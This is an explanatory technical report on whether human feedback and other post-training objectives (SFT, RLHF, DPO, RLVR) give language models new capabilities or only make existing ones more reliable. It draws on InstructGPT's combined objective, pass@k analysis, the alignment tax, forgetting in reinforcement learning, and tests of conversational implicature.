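# Whether human feedback and other added training objectives give language models capabilities that next-token prediction alone does not

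## The question, the objectives and what would count as a new capability

A large language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to text. Its developers first train it to predict the next token (a word or a piece of a word) in text from the web, books and code, now often trillions of tokens. The result is a base model. Almost every developer then trains it further on example answers, people's judgments of which of two answers is better, or results from a program that checks answers. This later training is called post-training.

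One example shows how human feedback changes a model's output. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) gave two OpenAI models a short Python function that computes binomial coefficients and asked what the list C in the code is for. GPT-3, a base model with 175 billion parameters, continued with four multiple-choice options lettered A to D, as if the question came from an exam paper. InstructGPT, which is GPT-3 after training with human feedback, explained that the list stores values of the binomial coefficient while the function loops. This is nearly right, but on each pass the list holds part of a row of Pascal's triangle. Ouyang and colleagues note beneath the example that GPT-3 also answers this question about half the time, so the two outputs don't show that human feedback taught it to answer questions about code.

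In this instance, the feedback made the model use an existing ability more often. The open question is whether training on a second objective ever gives a language model an ability that next-token prediction alone does not, or only makes existing abilities more dependable and easier to elicit.

From the start, OpenAI leaned towards the view that human feedback brings out capabilities a model already has. Its announcement of InstructGPT, *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), described the training as a way to "unlock" what was already in GPT-3, on the ground that it used under 2% of the compute and data of pretraining (the next-token stage) and so had little room to teach anything. This is only suggestive, because a little training can add a lot to a model that was nearly there, and the amounts have grown since. In *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback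 and post-training*, Lambert (2026) agrees with OpenAI about the older recipes ("Base models determine the ceiling") but leaves the matter open for large reinforcement learning runs. One example is the run for Olmo 3.1, an open 32-billion-parameter model, which took about 28 days on 224 GPUs and was still raising the model's scores when the team had to stop.

### What each objective scores

For a text made of tokens s₁, s₂, s₃ and so on, the next-token loss is

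L(θ) = − Σₜ log p(sₜ | s₁, …, sₜ₋₁; θ)

where θ stands for the model's parameters and the sum runs over every position t in the text. Training pushes this number down. If the model gave the actual next token a probability of 0.5, the loss at that position is 0.69; at a probability of 0.01 it is 4.6. The text does all the scoring. Nobody judges whether the passage is true or useful, and each prediction starts from the real preceding tokens, never from anything the model itself wrote. Jan Leike, who then led alignment research at OpenAI, described the consequence in Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022). Asked to explain the Moon landing to a six-year-old, GPT-3 might produce theories of gravity and the Big Bang, because it continues the prompt as though it stood on a random webpage.

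Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) keeps the next-token prediction loss but changes the training text. People write or select good responses to a set of prompts, and the model is scored on how well it predicts each token of those responses. Developers usually mask the prompt so that only the response counts towards the loss. Instruction tuning is the common case in which the examples are pairs of instructions and responses. In an example from the RLHF Book's *Instruction Fine-Tuning* chapter, a base model given a question about the capital of France may continue by asking for the capitals of Germany and Italy, while an instruction-tuned model answers Paris.

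Preference training learns from comparisons because recognising a good answer is often easier than writing one. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, gives an example from PRISM, a dataset of people's feedback on answers from many models. Someone asked who the president of South Africa was. One model named Jacob Zuma, while another named Cyril Ramaphosa, as of its last update, and suggested checking a recent source. The person preferred the second answer.

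A reward model learns to predict such choices. It is usually a language model whose last layer the developers have replaced with one that outputs a single number, r(x, y), for a response y to a prompt x. The usual assumption, known as the Bradley–Terry model, is that the chance of someone preferring response y⁺ to response y⁻ depends only on the gap between their scores:

P(y⁺ beats y⁻ | x) = σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) ), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

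A lead of one point means a 73% chance of winning, and a lead of two points means an 88% chance. Training adjusts the scores to make the choices people made as probable as possible. The data don't record why the Ramaphosa answer won. It is more up to date, longer and more cautious, and the reward model could learn to give higher scores for any of these qualities.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) then trains the language model against that score. The model writes a complete response, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm (classically proximal policy optimization, or PPO) makes high-scoring responses more probable. People score nothing at this stage, since the reward model stands in for them. Training maximises the average over prompts and responses of

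r(x, y) − β · log( π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) )

Here π is the model in training and π₀ is a frozen reference model, normally the SFT model that training started from. The average of the log term is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the output probabilities have moved from the reference model's. The number β sets how strongly the objective penalizes that movement, so the term is called the KL penalty. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, explain that the penalty is needed because the reward model is accurate only on text like the text it learned from, and because the outputs can otherwise collapse onto a few high-scoring answers.

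Direct preference optimization (DPO), the method that paper introduced, gets rid of the separate reward model. It starts from a known fact about the RLHF objective, namely that its exact optimum has a simple form:

π*(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · exp( r(x, y) / β ) / Z(x)

where Z(x) only rescales the probabilities so that they add up to one. Turned around, the equation expresses the reward through the two models: r(x, y) = β log( π*(y | x) / π₀(y | x) ) + β log Z(x). The Bradley–Terry model uses only differences between rewards for the same prompt, so Z(x), which would be hopelessly expensive to compute, cancels. What remains is a loss that applies directly to each human comparison:

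L = − log σ( β log( π(y⁺ | x) / π₀(y⁺ | x) ) − β log( π(y⁻ | x) / π₀(y⁻ | x) ) )

Training raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one, with larger updates for pairs that the model currently ranks in the wrong order. It uses people's comparisons directly, without a separate network to score responses, and the model doesn't need to generate anything during training.

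The formula for the optimum also bears on the main question, because on its face it favours the modest answer: the trained model is the reference model with its probabilities reweighted. I​t would be a mistake to stop there, though. Suppose β is 0.1 and one response earns a reward one point above all the others. Its odds then rise by a factor of e¹⁰, about 22,000, so that an answer the reference model would give once in a million tries comes up about once in fifty. An answer with a probability of exactly zero would stay at zero, but language models in their usual form give every sequence of tokens some probability, however small. Reweighting can therefore produce behaviour that nobody would have seen before. (The formula also describes a perfect optimum, which real training only approaches.)

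In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program replaces the reward model. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) defines the reward as 1 if a fixed checker accepts the response and 0 otherwise. The checker compares the final answer with the known one for mathematics and runs the tests for code. The KL penalty is optional. Human judgment affects training only through the choice of problems and checks. Because the model learns from its own attempts, it learns little or nothing from a problem on which every attempt fails, so training depends heavily on the starting model's success rate.

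### What "mixed" can mean

Mixing human feedback with next-token prediction can mean three things. In the strict sense, both losses contribute to the same update. OpenAI trained InstructGPT this way by adding a next-token term on pretraining text to the RLHF objective.

Far more often, developers apply the objectives in sequence, starting with pretraining, then SFT, then preference training and perhaps RLVR. By Lambert's count, Tülu 3, an open recipe from 2024, used roughly a million instruction examples, a million comparisons and then ten thousand RLVR prompts. The last stages of such a pipeline have no next-token loss. A KL penalty preserves some of its influence, though, because it discourages the model from moving away from a reference model that came from next-token training.

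SFT on its own counts as mixing objectives only in a loose sense, because it keeps the pretraining loss and changes only the data. One can still say the objective has changed if "objective" means what the model learns to imitate, which was text in general and is now good answers. But any ability that appears after SFT still comes from next-token prediction, given the right text.

These differences determine what a comparison between two models can show. If a finished assistant does something that its base model does not, the cause could be the human preferences or the example answers it was trained on before them. Only a comparison of the models just before and just after the preference stage can separate the two. Such pairs are not always available. For mathematics, Yue and colleagues compared base models with versions trained directly by RLVR. For code, their starting models had already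 been instruction-tuned, as is common in open work, because reinforcement learning straight from a base model tends to be unstable there. Base models also change over time. Lambert notes that better data mixtures are making newer ones more flexible, so a base model of 2026 may do without fine-tuning some of what GPT-3 did only after it.

### Formal and functional competence

If the stages of training contribute different things, the split might follow a distinction that cognitive scientists already make. *Dissociating Language and Thought in Large Language Models* (Mahowald, Blank and colleagues, 2024) separates two kinds of linguistic competence. Formal competence is getting the form of language right, including grammar, word formation and word meaning. For example, a speaker needs it to say "The dogs in my bedroom are asleep" rather than "is asleep", because the verb has to agree with "dogs"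 and not with the nearer "bedroom". Functional competence is using language to achieve things in the world, and it draws on abilities that are not specific to language, such as reasoning, world knowledge, keeping track of a situation and understanding other people. "You're 15, you can't go to a bar" is grammatically easy, but to say it at the right moment a speaker has to know about age limits and apply them to the person addressed.

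Formal and functional competence can differ even for a single phrase. Models are sensitive to the form of "the better the syntax, the better the semantics", but some had trouble inferring that if the syntax has improved, so has the semantics. Mahowald and colleagues count the meanings of words as formal and general knowledge of the things those words name as functional, but working out what a speaker is hinting at can belong to either.

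They interpreted the evidence as showing that predicting words is enough for formal competence, at least in English, while functional competence remained patchy and often depended on fine-tuning or outside tools. The failures they listed were those of models up to GPT-4. If they are right, a second objective should mainly improve functional competence and have little effect on grammar. They also cautioned that reports of models passing tests of theory of mind, the ability to reason about what other people know and believe, often concern fine-tuned models, so the results cannot simply be credited to word prediction. Because the human brain keeps language apart from other thinking, they suggested that models may need separate mechanisms for the two competences. They left open whether fine-tuning such as RLHF could induce that separation or engineers would have to build it in.

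### Four tests of a new capability

People who disagree about whether post-training creates capabilities often mean different things by "capability". To distinguish these meanings, this report applies four tests to each of the ten cases that follow: reliability, reach, difficulty of access and mechanism.

Reliability is the rate of success on the first attempt, which is what a user notices. GPT-3's reliability on the question about the list C was about one half.

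Reach is whether the model succeeds at all within a large number of attempts. The standard measure is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If a single attempt at a problem succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

With p = 0.01, the first attempt almost always fails, but the chance of at least one success in 256 attempts is 1 − 0.99²⁵⁶, or about 0.92. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) reports this pattern in Codex, a GPT model with further next-token training on public code and no human feedback. Codex solved 28.8% of the paper's programming problems with one sample per problem and 70.2% with 100. One problem printed in the paper had a success rate of 0.005 per sample, which implies a 39% chance of at least one success in 100 attempts and over 99% in 1,000.

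Training counts as sharpening if it raises success only at small k, where k is the number of attempts per problem, and as expansion if it raises success at large k too. Much of the dispute over reinforcement learning is about which of the two it does. The formula 1 − (1 − p)^k gives the chance of at least one success in k attempts at a single problem with success rate p, but it can't be applied to a benchmark's average. If a model always solves one of a benchmark's two problems and never solves the other, its average success rate is 0.5, and the formula predicts 99.9% at ten attempts when the true figure is still 50%. Even for a single problem, Chen and colleagues warn, using an estimated p gives a biased result. They instead draw n samples (200 in their case), count the c correct ones, and compute the share of all possible groups of k samples that contain at least one success, which is 1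 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. Results also depend on the sampling temperature, which controls how varied the samples are. For one of their models, the best temperature was 0.2 for one attempt and 0.8 for a hundred.

When k is large, a model can solve a problem by luck. If the answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, a blind guess has a 0.001 probability of being right, and 1,024 guesses have a 64% chance of including the right answer. Yue and colleagues therefore read a sample of the successful solutions to check the reasoning, and also used coding problems, where guessing a program that passes every test is close to impossible. Failures are ambiguous too. A model that fails all 256 attempts could still have a success rate of around 1%, and no finite number of attempts can show that the rate is zero.

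The access requirement is how much someone has to supply before the ability shows: an instruction, some worked examples in the prompt, or a set of training examples. Ouyang and colleagues wanted a fair baseline for InstructGPT, so two of them each spent an hour looking for the opening text that would best get GPT-3 to follow instructions. Post-training can save every later user that hour, which is very useful but isn't a new ability in any deep sense. Most people would say that an ability which appears after ten examples was already there, and that one which needs a million had to be taught, but nobody has a principled threshold between the two.

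The mechanistic test concerns the computation inside the model rather than its answers. Researchers can train a small classifier, called a probe, to read a quantity from the model's internal activity, or they can change that activity and see how the output changes. Changing the activity gives stronger evidence, because a probe may pick up information that the model never uses. By this test, an ability is not new if the base model already performs the computation and post-training only connects it to the answer.

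A model can easily pass one test for a new capability and fail another. Suppose a base model solves each of 100 arithmetic problems with probability 0.01. Its first-attempt score is 1%, but with 256 attempts per problem it solves about 92 of them. After RLVR, it solves 60 of the problems with probability 0.95 and never solves the other 40. Its first-attempt score rises to 57%, a large gain in reliability, but its reach falls from about 92 problems to 60, however many attempts it gets. If two worked examples in the prompt would have raised the base model's first-attempt score to 50%, most of the gain was already available through prompting. If experiments on the model's internals also found that it used the same routine for carrying digits before and after RLVR, the mechanism would not be new either.

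*Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) reports a real experiment with the opposite pattern. Qu trained three small language models on two operations on five-digit strings: moving the first digit to the end, and adding three to the first digit. All three models carried out each operation almost perfectly, but none solved any of 150 test problems that required chaining the two, even with 64 attempts per problem. Reinforcement learning left two of the models at zero. It raised the third to 48% on the first attempt and 50% within 64, averaged over three runs, which is expansion by any reading of pass@k. But this model could already do each operation separately, and Qu later found that it had solved 6 of 2,000 training prompts at least once before reinforcement learning began, so the ability to chain them was not wholly absent. From results like these, Qu argues that there is no general answer to whether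 reinforcement learning creates capabilities, because it depends on which parts of a solution, and which whole solutions, the base model can already produce.

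## InstructGPT: human feedback and next-token prediction in one training run

OpenAI trained InstructGPT on human feedback and next-token prediction together in the last stage of training. It made the model in three sizes, with 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters, each starting from the GPT-3 model of that size. Ouyang and colleagues also trained versions without next-token prediction in the last stage, and versions fine-tuned only to imitate example answers. Comparing these versions partly shows what each kind of training did.

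### Three steps

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors as labellers. They first wrote example answers to about 13,000 prompts, most of which they had also made up, and OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3 on these examples.

Next, the labellers ranked between four and nine model answers to each of about 33,000 prompts, mostly from customers of OpenAI's API (the interface through which developers use its models). Each ranking gave between six and 36 pairwise comparisons, which a reward model with six billion parameters was trained to predict. For labellers whose rankings were not in its training data, the reward model picked the preferred answer about 70% of the time, a little below the 73% rate at which the labellers agreed with one another.

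The last step was reinforcement learning on 31,000 customer prompts, without human labels. The model generated 256,000 answers, about eight per prompt, and the reward model scored each one. Nearly half of the prompts were requests for a piece of writing, such as a story or an advertisement. Under 3% were questions about a supplied text, which is relevant to what went wrong later.

### The combined objective

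In the last step, training maximised

J = E[ r(x, y) ] − β · E[ log( π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) ) ] + γ · E[ log π(z) ]

where E stands for an average. The first term is the reward model's score for an answer y that the model has just written to a customer's prompt x. The second is the KL penalty, in which π₀ is the fine-tuned model that this step started from. OpenAI set β to 0.02. In the third term, z is a passage drawn at random from GPT-3's pretraining text, and log π(z) is the log-probability that the model assigns to it. This is the ordinary next-token loss with its sign reversed, because here the aim is to make the total large. Its weight γ was 27.8.

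Ouyang and colleagues call the method PPO-ptx, after the reinforcement learning algorithm and the pretraining text. With the pretraining weight γ at zero, it becomes plain PPO. For every small batch, they added 27.8 times the gradient of the pretraining term to the gradient of the reward and KL terms, then updated the parameters. They used about two million web passages over the run. OpenAI accurately described this as "a small fraction" of GPT-3's original data, but the passages outnumbered scored answers eight to one. Pretraining text also made up a tenth of the data used in the starting model's supervised fine-tuning.

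The reward and the KL penalty are computed on answers to customers' prompts, while the pretraining term is computed on web text. The pretraining term still affects the answers because the same parameters determine the probabilities of both kinds of text. If those probabilities could be adjusted independently, the term would hardly affect the answers.

### What reweighting can and cannot do

Without the pretraining term, the best possible model is the reweighted one that the first section used to explain DPO. The derivation is short. For a single prompt, the objective is

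Σ π(y) · [ r(y) − β log( π(y) / π₀(y) ) ]

with the sum running over all possible answers. Substituting the reweighted model, π*(y) = π₀(y) · exp( r(y) / β ) / Z, turns this into

β log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π*)

The term β log Z does not depend on the model. The KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when π and π* are the same, so the optimal π is π*. At this optimum, each answer's new probability is proportional to its old probability times exp(reward/β).

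Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, and β is 0.5:

| Answer | Old probability | Reward | exp(reward/β) | Old probability × exp(reward/β) | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.900 | 0 | 1.0 | 0.900 | 0.44 |
| B | 0.099 | 1 | 7.4 | 0.732 | 0.36 |
| C | 0.001 | 3 | 403.4 | 0.403 | 0.20 |

The probability of answer C rises from one in a thousand to one in five. To have a 99% chance of seeing it at least once, a user would need about 4,600 samples from the old model but only 21 from the new one. The new model is far more reliable, but this is still sharpening, because the old model also produces C given enough samples.

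As the first section noted, reweighting can make any answer more likely unless its probability is exactly zero, and language models in their usual form give no answer a probability of zero. In practice, sampling sets the limit, because the model learns only from answers it produces. With eight tries at a prompt, an answer with probability 0.001 has less than a 1% chance of appearing. But if a certain way of answering has a one-in-a-thousand chance on every prompt, it will appear roughly 256 times in 256,000 answers, and each time the update will make it more likely on other prompts too. A way of answering with a one-in-a-billion chance will almost certainly not appear in that many answers.

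The limit can also shift during a run. Suppose a good answer needs two unusual steps, each with a one in a thousand chance, so that both come up together once in a million tries. If the reward model gives some credit for the first step alone, training can make that step common, and the full answer then comes up once in a thousand tries. A checker that rewards only complete solutions would give no credit for the first step alone.

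OpenAI set β to 0.02. At that value, a one-point lead in reward multiplies an answer's odds by e⁵⁰, or about 5 × 10²¹, so the formula's exact optimum would put nearly all the probability on the highest-scoring answer to each prompt. No run of 256,000 answers could reach that optimum, because for most prompts the highest-scoring answer never comes up. In practice, the number of samples and the length of the run constrain the model at least as much as the penalty does.

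### What changed in the answers

The best-known result is that labellers preferred the answers of the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. The small model more reliably gave people what they had asked for, but this does not mean it could do more. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible continuation of a short passage, it scored 55% and the large GPT-3 scored 78%.

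Labellers preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time, or 71% when GPT-3 was given a carefully chosen prompt with examples. On the Bradley–Terry scale, these are leads of about 1.7 and 0.9 points, so the prompt closed roughly half of the gap. At least that half reflected the difficulty of eliciting what GPT-3 could already do. Labellers who had produced none of the training data had similar preferences.

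These comparisons combine the effects of example answers and human preferences. To separate them, we can compare InstructGPT with the 175-billion-parameter model trained on the example answers alone (the SFT model). Labellers preferred InstructGPT 73% of the time. The SFT model differed slightly from the one used to start reinforcement learning, because it made more passes over the examples and saw no pretraining text. Preference training therefore improved first answers beyond what imitation had achieved. Preference ratings of single answers can't show whether the SFT model would have produced equally good answers somewhere among a few hundred samples.

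InstructGPT also made things up less often. On tasks such as summarising, where the answer should use only information from the supplied text, 21% of its answers included invented information, compared with 41% for GPT-3. This is another gain in reliability, and the example answers may account for part of it.

The results on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, seem to point more clearly to the preferences, though the evidence that preferences made the model more truthful is much weaker than the automatic scores suggest. With one standard prompt, an automatic grader judged 25% of GPT-3's answers both true and informative, compared with 27% after SFT, 75% after plain PPO and 69% for InstructGPT. Ouyang and colleagues mention in their acknowledgements that the automatic grading overstated the gains. Human graders found only small, though significant, improvements.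 At the smallest size, InstructGPT did slightly worse than GPT-3.

Some of the clearest evidence about access comes from an experiment on toxic language. Ouyang and colleagues had GPT-3 and InstructGPT continue passages with no instruction, with an instruction to be respectful, and with an instruction to be as biased and offensive as possible. An automatic scorer rated the toxicity of the continuations from 0 to 1. GPT-3 averaged 0.23 both with no instruction and when told to be respectful, and 0.29 when told to be offensive. InstructGPT also averaged 0.23 with no instruction, but 0.20 when told to be respectful and 0.40 when told to be offensive. The two models were about equally toxic by default, but instructions changed InstructGPT's output more, in both directions.

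The ability to follow instructions also carried over to kinds of text that were rare in the feedback. At least 96% of the data was in English. Given a request in French for a short story about a frog that travels back in time to ancient Greece, GPT-3 produced three more story assignments in French, while InstructGPT wrote the story. Given the same request in Swedish, InstructGPT wrote the story mostly in English. It also answered questions about code more reliably than GPT-3, such as the one about the list C in the first section.

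This transfer is interesting because nobody had to teach instruction-following separately for each language. But Ouyang and colleagues chose the prompts to illustrate it and did not measure it systematically. They also report that GPT-3 could do these tasks with more careful prompting. The knowledge of French and code came from pretraining, and post-training made it easier to access. These experiments provide no evidence on the test of mechanism, since they concern only what the models wrote.

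Gains of this kind may not require reinforcement learning. Hu, Tao and colleagues (2023), in *Aligning Language Models with Offline Learning from Human Feedback*, tried to get the benefit of preferences with next-token prediction alone. They used a reward model to score about 100,000 existing answers, then trained an eight-billion-parameter model to predict each answer with its score written in front. To get good answers from the trained model, they prompted it with a high score. On 160 test prompts, GPT-4 gave this model's answers an average grade of 7.06, against 7.02 for PPO and 6.45 for SFT. The offline methods needed about 9% of PPO's computing resources.

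Hu and colleagues also tried multiplying the loss on each answer by exp(reward/β), the factor in the reweighting formula. This did worse than SFT, with a grade of 5.62. But it was a weak test of the formula, because they set β to 5 and most rewards lay between −2.5 and 2.5. Most weights therefore fell between about 0.6 and 1.6, which favored good answers only weakly. Still, the success of the method with written scores suggests that much of what RLHF adds comes from the information in the comparisons, regardless of which loss is used to train on it.

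### The alignment tax

Plain PPO made the models worse at several standard tests. OpenAI called this an "alignment tax", meaning that training a model only on what customers ask for can worsen its performance on other tasks. The table gives scores that Ouyang and colleagues reported for the 175-billion-parameter models when the prompt included worked examples.

| Test | GPT-3 | SFT | Plain PPO | InstructGPT (PPO-ptx) |
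|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD v2: questions on a passage (F1) | 69.8 | 65.9 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP: questions that need counting or arithmetic on a passage (F1) | 35.3 | 35.9 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| French to English (BLEU) | 39.9 | 35.1 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
| HellaSwag: plausible continuations (% correct) | 79.1 | 74.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |
| RTE: does a conclusion follow from a passage? (% correct) | 61.4 | 70.0 | 71.1 | 76.5 |

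F1 measures how many words an answer shares with the reference answer, and BLEU measures how many short phrases a translation shares with a reference translation. Plain PPO lost 18 F1 points on SQuAD and 13 BLEU points on translation. Adding the pretraining term recovered all of the loss on SQuAD and about three quarters of it on DROP and translation, and raised the HellaSwag score above GPT-3's. It hardly changed labellers' preferences. Post-training did not lower scores on every benchmark, since each stage improved the score on RTE.

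The losses are in reliability, because each model gave one answer per question with no randomness in the sampling. They remained when the prompt contained worked examples, so prompting alone does not explain them. But some of the loss without examples may be superficial. On DROP without examples, GPT-3 scored 27.5, the SFT model 15.8 and InstructGPT 15.2, so most of the drop came before reinforcement learning, and the pretraining term did little to undo it. With examples, the SFT model did as well as GPT-3. The form of the answers may explain this. If the reference answer is "25 to 44" and a model replies in a full sentence that the age group with the second most people was 25 to 44, it is right but gets less than half marks.

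Ouyang and colleagues tested whether a stronger KL penalty could restore the scores on SQuAD and DROP, using the 1.3-billion-parameter model with GPT-3 as the reference. Even at β = 2, a hundred times the usual value, the scores did not fully recover, and the reward fell sharply. A pretraining weight of 20 or more restored both scores and lowered the reward much less. A likely reason is that the penalty compares the two models only on answers to customers' prompts, very few of which involved questions about a passage. The pretraining term uses many kinds of text, so it can protect abilities that the customers' prompts never require.

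Repairing the lost scores with a next-token prediction term doubled the training time, and when Ouyang and colleagues trained the small model for twice as long, its scores on SQuAD and DROP slipped slightly below GPT-3's again. They also warned that the term could bring back unwanted behavior learned from web text. The TruthfulQA results are consistent with this warning. With a prompt that combined worked examples and advice to answer only when certain, the automatic grader rated 59% of plain PPO's answers true and informative, but only 32% of InstructGPT's.

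### What later recipes put in its place

The models that OpenAI offered to customers in 2022 already used a slightly different method from the published one. Since then the pretraining term has mostly disappeared from the standard recipe. The RLHF objective in the 2026 survey by Liu and colleagues has a reward and a KL penalty and nothing else. Where a next-token term survives, it usually has different text in it. (Some researchers have gone the other way and brought feedback into pretraining itself.)

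One example is Kimi K2, a trillion-parameter model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Its technical report, *Kimi K2* (2025), describes a joint reinforcement learning stage in which the model learns from real and simulated environments. According to a summary of the report, also titled *Kimi K2*, the objective for this stage includes a "PTX loss" to prevent forgetting. The name comes from OpenAI's InstructGPT, which computed this loss on pretraining text, but Moonshot used good examples selected by hand. In effect, Moonshot combined reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning instead of pretraining.

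Two papers suggest why other developers can do without such a term. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) compares SFT with reinforcement learning across several tasks and model families, and finds that reinforcement learning causes much less forgetting of earlier abilities. This is mainly because the model trains on answers it has just written, and the KL penalty contributes little. *RL's Razor* (2025) finds that, whatever the training method, forgetting depends on how far the model has moved from the base model, measured by KL divergence on the new task. The two findings fit together because a model that learns from its own answers tends to stay close to the base model even without a penalty for moving away.

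InstructGPT does not fit this account easily. Its SFT model lost 4 points on SQuAD, while its plain PPO model, which trained on its own answers, lost 18. If forgetting depends on distance, the PPO model must have moved further from GPT-3 than the SFT model did. That is plausible for a long run with a weak penalty, but it would mean that training a model on its own answers does not guarantee that it stays close to the original model.

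*Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training* (Shen, Milani and colleagues, 2026) presents the closest modern counterpart to PPO-ptx. It studies a form of RLVR in which the model writes a group of answers to each problem and training favours those that score above the group's average. If the model stops finding the solution to a problem it used to solve, it therefore gets no signal that could bring the solution back.

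To address this, they store correct answers as the model finds them and add a next-token term on a sample of these, with a weight of 0.1. They sample more heavily from problems on which the model has recently done badly. On competition mathematics with the eight-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model, reinforcement learning with this term reached 41.3% first-attempt success and 75.5% pass@64, compared with 34.4% and 68.8% without it. With a smaller Llama model, first-attempt success stayed at about 20% while pass@64 rose from 42.7% to 57.8%. Across eight combinations of model and task, pass@64 rose every time and first-attempt success rose in seven.

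In mathematics and coding, the added term mainly preserved the base model's ability to solve problems within 64 attempts (pass@64), which ordinary reinforcement learning reduced. In cryptarithms, puzzles in which letters stand for digits, the term also helped the model solve new problems. Ordinary reinforcement learning mostly stopped improving within 150 steps and ended at 31.8% both on the first attempt and within 64. With the added term, the model reached 58.6% on the first attempt and 59.4% within 64. Next-token prediction on old successes kept the model able to sample correct answers, so reinforcement learning could solve problems it would otherwise never have reached.

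To find the source of the forgetting, Shen and colleagues ran supervised fine-tuning on the successful answers from a reinforcement learning run, once in their original order and once shuffled. On mathematics with a three-billion-parameter Qwen model, pass@64 was 51.9% with the original order and 59.4% with the shuffled order. Both runs used the same answers and loss function, so the order alone caused the difference. A model that generates its own training data keeps changing what it trains on, and it loses some of what it learned earlier.

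They also tried a KL penalty, with results much like OpenAI's. A penalty for departing from the base model can only preserve what that model could already do. In coding, where the base model solved nearly everything it was going to solve within 64 tries, the penalty preserved most of that ability. In mathematics, it produced smaller gains and more forgetting than the stored answers did at the same learning rate (the size of each update). The next-token term also made training more stable. Ordinary reinforcement learning collapsed at the two highest learning rates, while training with stored answers kept improving. In 2022, Ouyang and colleagues had similarly found that plain PPO broke down at high learning rates and that mixing in web text made the choice of rate less critical.

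## Understanding what a speaker implies, before and after fine-tuning

InstructGPT became better at doing what people asked. But people often leave their main point unsaid, and training on their judgments might also help a model work out what they mean. Suppose Esther asks Juan "Can you come to my party on Friday?" and he answers "I have to work". Juan hasn't literally said whether he'll come, but Esther understands his answer as a refusal because she assumes it is relevant and knows that he can't be in both places at once.

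Linguists call an unstated message of this kind a conversational implicature. The philosopher Paul Grice explained it by a cooperative principle. Listeners assume that a speaker is trying to contribute something useful, so when the literal meaning doesn't seem useful, they look for one that would be. A speaker can cancel an implicature without contradiction. "Eddie has three bicycles" suggests that he has exactly three, but the speaker can add that he in fact has ten.

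Pragmatics is the study of how context shapes meaning. It mostly concerns functional competence, though some implicatures are nearly fixed conventions of the language ("some" almost always suggests "not all").

### A yes-or-no test

Ruis, Khan and colleagues (2022) tested whether language models understand such answers in *The Goldilocks of Pragmatic Understanding*, which they revised in 2023 to include GPT-4. They used 600 short exchanges in which the reply implies yes or no. For each exchange, they wrote two texts that differed only in ending with "which means yes" or "which means no". A model passed if it gave the correct text the higher probability. This test is lenient because a model can pass without producing the answer itself. They had no access to probabilities for ChatGPT and GPT-4, so they prompted those two models to write "yes" or "no".

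They repeated every item in six different wordings and averaged the results. Guessing would score 50%. Twenty native English speakers averaged 86.2%, and some of their apparent mistakes were errors in the answer key. For example, the key listed "I'm drowning in work" as meaning "no" in reply to "Are you busy?"

The models fell into four groups: base models, a chatbot fine-tuned on dialogue, and two kinds of instruction-tuned model. For the first kind, which includes T0 and Flan-T5, annotators wrote an instruction for a whole dataset, so thousands of examples might begin with the same request to translate a sentence. For the second, people wrote a separate instruction for each example, so a request for a poem might be followed by a question about tax.

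The table gives the average accuracy of some of the models, with no worked examples in the prompt and with five.

| Model | Training after pretraining | No examples | Five examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (175B) | none | 57.7% | 68.7% |
| Cohere (52B) | none | 58.5% | 65.1% |
| BlenderBot (2.7B) | dialogue | 53.4% | 53.3% |
| Flan-T5 (11B) | one instruction per dataset | 60.8% | 61.7% |
| Cohere-command (52B) | one instruction per example | 60.2% | 75.4% |
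| text-davinci-001 | SFT | 72.3% | 74.5% |
| text-davinci-002 | SFT | 70.6% | 79.6% |
| text-davinci-003 | RLHF | 71.2% | 79.7% |
| GPT-4 | RLHF | 81.8% | 82.0% |

Ruis and colleagues concluded that pretraining alone had not yet produced pragmatic understanding, and that instruction tuning with one instruction per example was important for it. They did not rule out that much larger base models would develop it without tuning. They extended the trend in GPT-3's scores in a straight line and estimated that a version with 642 billion parameters would match people.

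The part about one instruction per example is less well supported, because the two kinds of instruction-tuned model also started from different base models and learned from different data. Nobody had trained the same model both ways, and Ruis and colleagues acknowledged that they could not be certain without that experiment. Model size does not explain the difference in scores, since a Cohere-command model with only six billion parameters scored 66.3% without examples, above the larger Flan-T5.

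Cohere-command allows a cleaner comparison, because Cohere fine-tuned it from the 52-billion-parameter base model in the table. With five examples in the prompt, it scored about ten points higher than that base model.

### Supervised fine-tuning or reinforcement learning?

When the paper first appeared, OpenAI had not published how it trained the models it sold, and many people assumed that all of them had been through RLHF. Citing OpenAI's later documentation, Ye, Chen and colleagues (2023) report in *A Comprehensive Capability Analysis of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 Series Models* that OpenAI made text-davinci-001 and text-davinci-002 by supervised fine-tuning on answers written by people and on model outputs that labellers had rated 7 out of 7. Of the three text-davinci models, OpenAI used reinforcement learning against a reward model only for text-davinci-003.

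So the jump from GPT-3 to text-davinci-001, from 57.7% to 72.3% with no examples in the prompt, came from next-token prediction on selected text. Human judgment still played a part, because people chose which model outputs to include. If some of those outputs came from models trained with RLHF, the fine-tuning could also have passed on some of RLHF's effects.

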